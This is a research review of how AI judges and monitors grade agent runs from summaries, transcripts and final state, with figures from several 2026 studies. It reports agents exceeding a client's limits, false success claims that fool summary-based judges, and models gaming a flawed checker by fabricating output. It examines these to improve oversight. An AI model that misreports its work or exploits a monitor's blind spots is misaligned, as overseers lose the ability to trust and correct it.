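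They also made 637 pairs of runs, each with one faulty run and a clean counterpart. Sauron caught 97% of the faulty runs and flagged 2% of the clean ones, for a paired discrimination of 0.95. Autorubric, a judge that read the full transcript in its prompt, caught 84% and flagged 13%, for a discrimination of 0.71. Sauron's advantage was largest on conflicts between what the agent did or claimed and the final state. In one group, where an action silently failed to change anything, Sauron's discrimination was 1.00 and Autorubric's was −0.20. Autorubric could not inspect the final state, but Gandalf, which had both the state and the full transcript, still scored −0.10.

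Sauron's accuracy came from having access to the transcript, not from searching it. On a smaller set of 860 criteria, putting the full transcript in Sauron's context raised F1 by 0.01 and tripled the cost, while taking away access to the transcript lowered F1 by 0.15. Removing the model that checked interpretations lowered F1 by 0.03 and the cost by about a third. Removing the gist left F1 unchanged but raised the cost by 15%, so this short overview made the judge's searches cheaper.

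### The agent's account and the recorded evidence

*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) tests how the agent's account affects a judge that can also search. It uses 150 recorded runs from OS-Harm, a benchmark in which human annotators marked whether computer-using agents had done something harmful.

One judge read the agent's reasoning at every step and a caption of the final screen. A second judge saw neither and instead used read-only tools to list the steps, read the text on each screen, compare screens, open screenshots and inspect the original files. It had to write a plan of which harms to check for before the tools would return evidence. A third judge had both the agent's account and the tools. The table shows the results with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the judge. They cover the 147 runs where all three judges gave a verdict,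 except for the average numbers of tool calls, which cover all 150 runs.

| Judge | Catch rate | Over-rejection | Tool calls per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's account only | 67% | 7% | None |
| Recorded evidence only | 64% | 16% | 24.1 |
| Account and evidence | 69% | 16% | 12.6 |
| Flag if either of the first two judges does | 77% | 17% | 24.1 |

Combining the first two judges' flags raised both the catch rate and over-rejection by about ten points compared with the account alone. The combination therefore did not separate harmful from harmless runs any better, but it did catch harms that one judge had missed. The judge with the account caught eight that the evidence-only judge missed, mostly cases where the agent followed a harmful instruction without leaving a visible change, and missed six that the evidence-only judge caught.

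The evidence was more valuable in two other environments, where the judges searched the final state (the files or browser data that the agent had changed) rather than a recording. Among 44 harmful runs involving files, the judge with only the transcript caught 68% and the one with only the final state caught 89%. Among 22 harmful browser runs, the figures were 23% and 95%. The effect of a shell command is usually clear from its text, but the effect of a click may not be clear from its record. The state-only judge gave no verdict on 26 of the 75 browser runs, though none of those was harmful.

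On OS-Harm, the judge that had the account as well as the evidence made about half as many tool calls as the evidence-only judge. It made 7.4 evidence-gathering calls per run, compared with 18.5 for the evidence-only judge. Setia and colleagues conclude that a judge stops looking when it has an account of what happened. Part of the drop may be due to efficiency, because one call could give this judge a step's reasoning, code and screen text. Its verdicts on OS-Harm were also no worse overall. But in one browser run, the judge found the harm from the final state alone and missed it when it also had the transcript.

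A smaller experiment changed the text around a harmful command but kept the command and its result the same. When the task asked the agent to confirm compliance, the transcript-only judge caught four of six harmful runs. When the task also described the work as authorized, that judge caught one of six. The judges that could inspect the machine caught all six in both cases, including the one that also read the transcript. The samples are too small to show how large the effect is, but they suggest that a judge can safely read a misleading account if it also checks the evidence.

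### A learned summary beside the transcript

In *TRACE*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a summary to guide a judge that still reads the whole run. They reject judging from the summary alone because compression can discard local details. In the notation used earlier, the verdict is V(T, S) instead of V(S).

The summary S is a set of 16 numerical vectors, not text. A language model reads the trajectory followed by 16 learned query tokens, and the model's internal values at those positions become S. A second model then reads the full trajectory followed by S and estimates the probability that the run is unsafe. The researchers train the two parts together on runs with known labels, so S ends up holding information that helps predict the verdict.

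TRACE had the highest accuracy with all four models and on all three benchmarks, with gains of up to 12.6 percentage points over the strongest alternative. With Qwen3-8B, it scored 91.6% on ASSEBench, compared with 83.1% for MAGE, a monitor that updates a text memory as the run proceeds, and 80.2% for Qwen3-8B trained directly on full trajectories. On the other two benchmarks, TRACE was less than two points ahead of either method.

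TRACE's advantage over MAGE grew with length. On LongSafety, TRACE's safety score fell from about 79% to 76% as the context grew to more than 8,000 words, while MAGE's fell from about 78% to 55%. MAGE has to select what to remember before the run ends, whereas TRACE compresses the finished run. But 8,000 words is short compared with many agent runs.

Removing S lowered accuracy on another benchmark, R-Judge, from 93.4% to 47.9%. Training changed only a small final layer of the judge, and most of the learning took place in the part that produces S, so the drop does not show that the full transcript was nearly useless. The model trained directly on full trajectories is a fairer comparison, and it scored 92.4%.

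TRACE does not reduce how much the judge has to read, so it cannot help when a transcript is too long for the judge's context window. S is also unreadable to people and contains no step numbers, so if TRACE flagged the refund run, a reviewer would still have to find the error at step 41.

### Reports for human reviewers

Human reviewers need a readable index even more than models do. *TRANSECT* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool developed at AISI for runs too long to read in full. The tool takes a transcript and a description of the evaluation, including the categories of behavior the reviewer wants to see. Some of its scanners extract recorded events, such as messages from the operator, without a model, and others use models to label what the agent was doing. The tool then produces a report that puts the events, labels and token use on one timeline, with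 links to the original turns.

The researchers used it on an AI research run that generated almost 13 million tokens. The main agent produced 580 outputs and started 79 sub-agents, which did most of the work. Claude Opus 4.7 labeled each of the main agent's outputs five times, and all five labels for the type of research activity matched for 81.7% of the outputs. This measures how consistent the model is, not whether its labels are correct.

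Only two of the 580 outputs had the label for forming hypotheses. The agent may have done little of this, but each output could have only one main label, so the scanner may have missed hypotheses that appeared alongside other work. Pilditch and colleagues therefore treat a missing label as weak evidence that the behavior was absent. A reviewer can follow the links to check those two outputs, but would have to read other parts of the run to find any missed hypotheses.

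The tool also found 922 cases in which one agent session read a file that another had written. These records help a reviewer follow a document between agents, but they do not show whether the second agent used what it read. The labels for sub-agents describe what the main agent asked them to do, which may differ from what they did. A refund system would likewise need to distinguish a request to a payments sub-agent from the payment itself.

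Transect leaves the final judgment to the reviewer, but its report influences which parts of the run the reviewer reads. *From Scores to Process Evidence*, the abstract of a 2026 ICML talk on a similar method, lists the boundary between helping a reviewer and automating the judgment as an open question.

### When the judge has no reason to look

A judge that searches only when it is unsure will often miss an error if the summary gives it no reason for doubt. Let r be the probability that the judge opens the decisive step when the summary omits the error. If the judge is then as likely to catch the error as it would have been with a complete summary, the chance that it sees the error rises from p to

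p′ = p + (1 − p)·r

In the earlier example, p was 0.7 and c − f was 0.85, so paired discrimination was 0.595. If the judge opens the decisive step half the time (r = 0.5), p′ is 0.85 and discrimination rises to about 0.72. If a confident summary lowers r to 0.1, p′ is 0.73 and discrimination is about 0.62.

Giving a judge access to the transcript is not enough to make its verdicts reliable. In Sheshanarayana and Goli's experiment, judges that could request hidden events lost a larger share of their correct verdicts than judges that judged directly, though the models differed widely. With tool calls hidden on AgentDojo, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 6.4% of its correct verdicts when judging directly and 3.4% when it could request events, but GPT-OSS-120B lost 15.1% when judging directly and 55.7% when it could request events. The records in this experiment had markers where events were missing, which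 a fluent summary usually lacks.

One remedy is to require a search for every criterion, even when the summary seems convincing. The judge would then have to open the refund tool's output before passing the refund run. Another is to get a verdict from the evidence before showing the judge any summary, then compare it with a separate verdict based on the summary. Setia and colleagues tested a similar arrangement with their account-only and evidence-only judges on OS-Harm. The error rate was 20% when they accepted every combined verdict and 15% when they set aside the runs on which the two judges disagreed, which left verdicts on 84% of the runs.

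Neither remedy reliably catches a fault that nobody thought to ask about, such as the refund agent revealing another customer's address. A general search for harm might find it. Otherwise, a judge would have to read the original text of some runs, or of randomly chosen parts of them, even when the summary shows no sign of a problem.

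## Measuring where a pipeline loses errors and what its scores can support

When a pipeline passes a failed run, the verdict alone does not show whether the summarizer dropped the fault or the judge overlooked it. The two problems need different fixes, and a team can tell them apart by judging the same runs from three records.

### A test that separates the two losses

The test needs runs with a known fault, each matched with a clean run that differs only in that fault. The summarizer processes all the runs without being told which are faulty. A person, or a model that knows the fault, then checks whether each summary mentions it. This is much easier than the open-ended search for omissions that Fox and colleagues' judges did badly, because the checker only has to answer a specific question, such as whether the summary states that the refund call failed. The share of faulty runs whose summaries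 mention the fault is p, the probability that the error survives summarizing.

The judge then reads each faulty run as a summary, as a full transcript, and as a summary with the fault written in. It reads the clean runs in the same forms. As in the earlier example, let p be 0.7, and let the judge flag 90% of summaries that contain the fault and 5% of those that don't. Suppose also that it catches 75% of faulty runs from the full transcript and over-rejects 10% of clean ones. The results would be:

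| What the judge reads | Catch rate | Over-rejection | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 64.5% | 5% | 0.595 |
| Summary with the fault written in | 90% | 5% | 0.85 |
| Full transcript | 75% | 10% | 0.65 |

Adding the fault to the summary raises discrimination by 0.255, to 0.85, and this difference is the loss from the summarizer's omissions. The remaining 0.15 below a perfect score is the judge's loss, because the edited summary states the fault. The edited summary also scores 0.20 higher than the full transcript, which is the judge's gain from a shorter and clearer record. That gain is smaller than the summarizer's loss, so the pipeline scores 0.055 below full-context judging. It would score higher only if 0.85·p exceeded 0.65, which requires p to be above about 0.765.

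The added sentence should resemble what the summarizer would have written and appear at the right point in the sequence of events. A warning at the top of the summary would make the judge look better than it is. The clean summaries need a matching edit, such as a sentence reporting that the refund call succeeded, so that the judge isn't just reacting to an extra sentence. Testers can also compare the catch rate for faults they wrote in with the rate for faults that survived summarization without an edit. If the two rates differ a lot, the edits are probably too obvious or too vague.

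The summarizer can also invent faults, which the clean runs reveal. If the summary of a clean run contains an invented fault, the testers can remove it and have the judge read the summary again. If over-rejection then fell from 5% to 2%, for example, three of the five percentage points would have come from the summarizer.

The closest published experiment is Sheshanarayana and Goli's restoration test, which used mechanically shortened records and restored all the hidden events rather than only the decisive one. It also excluded the runs that the judge got wrong when it read the full transcript. A pipeline test should include those runs, since a summary may help the judge get some of them right.

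Small tests are often inconclusive. With 100 faulty runs, a measured p of 0.7 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.61 to 0.79, which includes the break-even value. With 400, the interval narrows to roughly 0.65 to 0.75. The break-even value is also an estimate, so a real comparison would need more runs than that.

### What to hold fixed

When comparing scores from summaries and full transcripts, the same model must judge every record. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical prompts to scan agent transcripts for flaws in the benchmarks. One scan looked for runs in which the agent could see the answer. GPT-5.4 caught 70% of these and wrongly flagged 16% of the other runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 42% and wrongly flagged 5%. A team that used one model on summaries and the other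 on transcripts could mistake this difference for an effect of summarizing.

The rubric matters for the same reason. If only the summary judge is instructed to fail any run whose outcome it cannot verify, it will catch more faults and reject more good runs, regardless of how good the summaries are.

The judge should have the same limits on reasoning and searching whether it reads the summary or the transcript. The summary's length limit should also stay fixed when testers add a missing fault. If the limit is 500 tokens and describing the fault takes 30, they should cut 30 tokens of routine detail to make room. Otherwise the edited summary benefits from extra length as well as from the added fault. The full transcript must also fit in the judge's context window, or the test will compare the summary with a truncated record.

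Comparisons across different sets of runs are hard to interpret. Mohl and colleagues cite BenchGuard, a tool for auditing benchmarks. One of its models found 91.7% of the known flaws in one benchmark when given full agent transcripts, up from 83.3% without them. On a second benchmark, where only summaries of the transcripts were available, the gains were inconsistent. The summaries may explain the inconsistency, but the benchmarks also differed in other ways.

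Even with all of this fixed, a judge may give different verdicts on the same transcript. The judges in the restoration test sometimes did, even though Sheshanarayana and Goli had set the models' temperature to zero, which removes deliberate randomness. Judging some of the full transcripts twice would show how much of a measured loss is ordinary variation in the verdicts.

### Building runs with known faults

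Natural faults can be too rare for a test, so Mohl and colleagues also planted some. They gave agents the reference solution in a hidden message, replaced working tools with ones that timed out or returned a server error, and deleted instructions about the answer's format. They removed the hidden messages from the transcripts before running the scanners.

Every agent in the first group had the solution, but the transcripts rarely showed this clearly. The agents often did the task in good faith, and some wrote their own solutions and failed. When the researchers told agents to announce that they knew the answer or to search for it online, the scanners flagged almost every run, but those runs were much less realistic.

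Planting a cause therefore does not guarantee a visible fault. If testers replace the refund tool with one that always fails, some agents will tell the customer that the refund failed, and those runs will contain no false claim of success. The testers have to confirm that the fault is in the transcript before checking the summary for it. Otherwise they will blame the summarizer for leaving out something it never received.

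Mohammadi's method of inserting faults into correct runs avoids this problem, but a scripted agent does not react to the fault as a real one might. A real agent that gets an error at step 41 may mention it at step 42, which gives the summarizer a second chance to notice. Tests with inserted faults could therefore underestimate p, although tests with conspicuous faults could overestimate it. Mohl and colleagues used their planted cases only to develop the scanners and measured accuracy on unmodified runs. The same division would suit a summarizing pipeline.

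### Auditing real runs

Auditing unmodified runs takes a lot of reading. Mohl and colleagues calculated that a useful estimate of a catch rate requires about 100 confirmed faulty runs. If 10% of runs are faulty, reviewers would have to read about 1,000. To save time, the researchers aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged runs from each benchmark, then weighted each run by the number of runs it represented. But the reviewers could see the scanners' output, which may have influenced their labels.

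*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents that look for security weaknesses stay within the limits a client has set. Each task hides a code that an agent can reach only by breaking those limits, so submitting the code proves a violation. If an agent doesn't submit the code, a judge searches the full transcript rather than a summary. Caldwell and colleagues hid the judge's verdicts from the reviewer.

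They first compared the judge with five human annotators on 100 runs. It caught all 74 runs with violations but cleared only 17 of the 26 acceptable runs, or 65.4%. Because they had access to these runs while developing the judge, they drew a second sample of 100 from the main experiment, 50 that the judge had flagged and 50 that it had not. One expert labeled them without knowing the judge's verdicts or which model had produced each run. The expert agreed with 36 of the 50 flags and found no violations in the 50 unflagged runs.

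In this sample, the judge cleared 50 of 64 acceptable runs, or 78%, but the sample had a much larger share of flagged runs than the full data. The judge had flagged 331 of all 1,213 runs, so each flagged run in the sample stood for 6.62 runs and each unflagged run for 17.64. The 14 wrong flags represent about 93 runs, and the 50 correct clearances represent 882. Across the full data, the judge cleared an estimated 882 / (882 + 93), or 90.5%, of acceptable runs.

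The measured catch rate of 36 out of 36 is considerably uncertain. Finding no violations in 50 of the 882 unflagged runs is compatible with a violation rate of up to about 6% across all 882, or some 50 missed violations. The 36 confirmed flags represent about 238 violations, so the true catch rate could be as low as about 82%.

A reviewer auditing a summarizing pipeline must read the transcripts, because a reviewer who reads only the summaries will miss the same omissions as the judge. The runs that passed deserve the most attention, because most of the omitted faults end up there. When the reviewer finds a fault in one of these runs, checking the summary shows whether the summarizer left it out or the judge ignored it.

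### From verdicts to a success rate

Suppose the pipeline and the full-context judge from the first example each grade 1,000 runs, 300 of which failed, with the same error rates as in that example.

| | Pipeline | Full-context judge |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs passed | 665 | 630 |
| Failed runs passed | 107 | 75 |
| All runs passed | 772 | 705 |
| Failures as a share of passed runs | 14% | 11% |
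| Reported success rate (true rate: 70%) | 77% | 71% |

The full-context judge reports nearly the right success rate partly by luck, because its 75 false passes almost cancel its 70 wrong rejections. If only 100 of the 1,000 runs had failed, the true success rate would be 90%, but the full-context judge would report 83.5% and the pipeline 89%. In the original example, both have an overall accuracy of about 86%, even though the full-context judge is better at distinguishing failed runs from successful ones.

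If a team has measured a judge's error rates, it can correct the reported rate:

true failure rate = (flag rate − over-rejection) / (catch rate − over-rejection)

The pipeline flags 22.85% of the runs, so the estimate is (0.2285 − 0.05) / 0.595 = 0.30, which is correct. Caldwell and colleagues applied this formula to the runs their judge reviewed. For Claude Opus 4.8, it raised the estimated share of runs that stayed within the client's limits from 70.0% to 77.4%. The correction applies only to the total, so the team still doesn't know which of the passed runs should have failed.

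It can also mislead when agents make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose two agents each succeed on 70% of tasks, but summaries keep 90% of the first agent's faults and only 50% of the second's. The pipeline would report success rates of 72% and 82%. Correcting both with the average catch rate of 64.5% would widen the gap, giving 61% and 79%. A fair comparison needs a separate value of p for each agent. In the phone-agent study by Wang and colleagues, more accurate judges ranked agents more correctly, but only one of the six judging methods included a step-by-step summary, so the result is weak evidence about this problem.

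### When scores choose between runs

Teams also use verdicts to select runs, for example to pick the best of several attempts or collect training examples. In the 1,000-run example, the summaries omit the fault in 90 of the 300 failed runs, and the judge passes about 86 of those. The summaries include the fault in the other 210 failed runs, and the judge passes 21 of those. Runs with omitted faults therefore make up 30% of all failed runs but 80% of the failed runs that the pipeline selects.

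Adding a second judge that reads the same summary would increase the share of missed failures whose fault was left out of the summary. If a run passed only when two judges with independent errors both passed it, about 2 failures with a visible fault would get through, along with 81 whose fault was missing from the summary. Real judges are less independent. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, cites a result that nine leading judges together provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

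A second summary from the same model could include a fault the first one missed if omissions are random, but not if the model always leaves out that kind of fault. Testers can tell which is happening by summarizing each faulty run several times and checking whether the same faults are left out each time.

Selection is least reliable on hard tasks. If only 100 of 1,000 attempts succeeded, the pipeline would pass 95 successes and about 320 failures, so 77% of the selected attempts would be failures. The full-context judge would do little better, at 71%. All of these figures are calculated from the assumed error rates, not measured on a real pipeline.

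### When scores reward training

In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, an agent attempts the same task several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If the judge gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, successful runs average 0.95 with the pipeline and failed runs average 0.355. Subtracting the group's average removes whatever both kinds of run receive, so the useful signal is the difference, 0.595. This difference equals paired discrimination if the clean runs represent successful runs in general. Gupta and Joshi call it J and explain that it scales the learning signal when errors are random.

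By this measure, the pipeline's signal is about 8% weaker than the full-context judge's 0.65. The practical disadvantage might be larger, because the pipeline makes more false passes. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) modeled reward errors by their false-positive and false-negative rates and ran experiments on Python programming. Gupta and Joshi report that when J was 0.3, models scored 16.0 if most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 if most were false passes, compared with 20.8 for an error-free reward.

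Moderate random errors may do little harm. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the best score during training was 0.892 when the false-positive and false-negative rates were both 5%, and 0.869 when both were 30%. But the score was still 0.781 when both were 50%, where a pass gave no information about correctness, so the experiment could show only a small effect from errors. All runs also used the same random seed.

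Errors that an agent can learn to trigger are more dangerous. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums of decimal numbers and introduced specific errors into an otherwise perfect checker. Random errors and consistent wrong rejections mostly slowed learning. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models learned to write Python-like code and make up its output, and accuracy collapsed, from 85.6% to 0.6% according to Gupta and Joshi. Accepting any answer containing "Certainly" did less damage, because the models could add the word and still do the arithmetic, but accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes, since even an initially rare error could cause a collapse.

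Applying this to summaries is an inference. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of judges for agents. The phone-agent experiment by Wang and colleagues is one, but it used mechanically shortened records instead of summaries. Still, an omission from a summary could have the same effect as the word "python" if it depends on something the agent controls.

Suppose all eight attempts at the refund task fail, and the summarizer reports a tool error only when the agent mentions it. Four agents admit the failure, and their runs pass 10% of the time. The other four don't mention the error and claim success, and their runs pass 95% of the time. Training would then reinforce the false claims, even though no attempt issued a refund. With correct rewards, all eight would score zero and the group would provide no learning signal. As false claims became more common, p would fall, so a value measured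 before training would soon be out of date.

Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring error rates on the agent's own outputs at the start and end of training, and tracking a trusted reward alongside the one used for training. For a refund agent, the trusted reward could come from the shop's payment records. Using such a reward only occasionally may not be enough. The survey reports that in the arithmetic experiments, a correct check at every tenth step meant progress was delayed instead of reaching a plateau, but preventing a collapse took a correct check at every second step.

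### Summaries that guide training without setting the reward

A summary can also help training without deciding which runs succeeded. *What and When to Distill* uses the task's own reward for that decision and lets additional information adjust how much each action counts. A copy of the agent's model, called the teacher, receives information from after the action, such as the environment's response. For each token of the action, the method compares two log-probabilities:

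Δ = log-probability with the later information − log-probability without it

It then multiplies the token's update by a weight based on exp(Δ) if the run scored above its group's average, or exp(−Δ) if it scored below. Actions that look better in hindsight therefore get more credit in an above-average run, and actions that look worse get more blame in a below-average one. The weight has fixed limits, and its influence fades during training. In the refund run, a summary that omitted the error could shift blame to the wrong step, but the weighting could not turn the failure into a success. A small additional term pulls the agent's actions directly toward the teacher's, so a bad summary could still have some influence apart from the weighting.

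In one experiment, the researchers had a judge model read each run and write a short critique for the teacher. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on household tasks in ALFWorld and shopping tasks in WebShop. The table shows the trained agents' success rates.

| Information given to the teacher | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher, ordinary GRPO | 75.3% | 64.1% |
| The environment's response to each action | 90.0% | 80.1% |
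| Summary by Kimi-K2.6 | 86.7% | 78.1% |
| Summary by Qwen2.5-7B | 76.4% | 69.2% |
| Summary by Kimi-K2.6, which also read a successful run | 89.4% | 81.8% |
| Summary by Qwen2.5-7B, which also read a successful run | 76.7% | 68.8% |

Kimi's summaries were nearly as useful as the raw responses, and slightly more useful on WebShop when Kimi had a successful run for comparison. Qwen's helped much less. The researchers suggest that Qwen's 32,000-token window cut off evidence in the long WebShop runs, while Kimi's 256,000-token window could usually hold the whole run. They did not measure this, and the results support it only weakly. Qwen's summaries did about 9 points worse than Kimi's on WebShop, but they also did about 10 points worse on ALFWorld, where the observations are short. When both models had a successful run to read, the gap was about 13 points on each benchmark. Qwen was probably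 a weaker summarizer even when nothing was missing from its input. Checking whether its summaries include the step that decided each run, and repeating the check on runs that fit in its window, would separate the two explanations.
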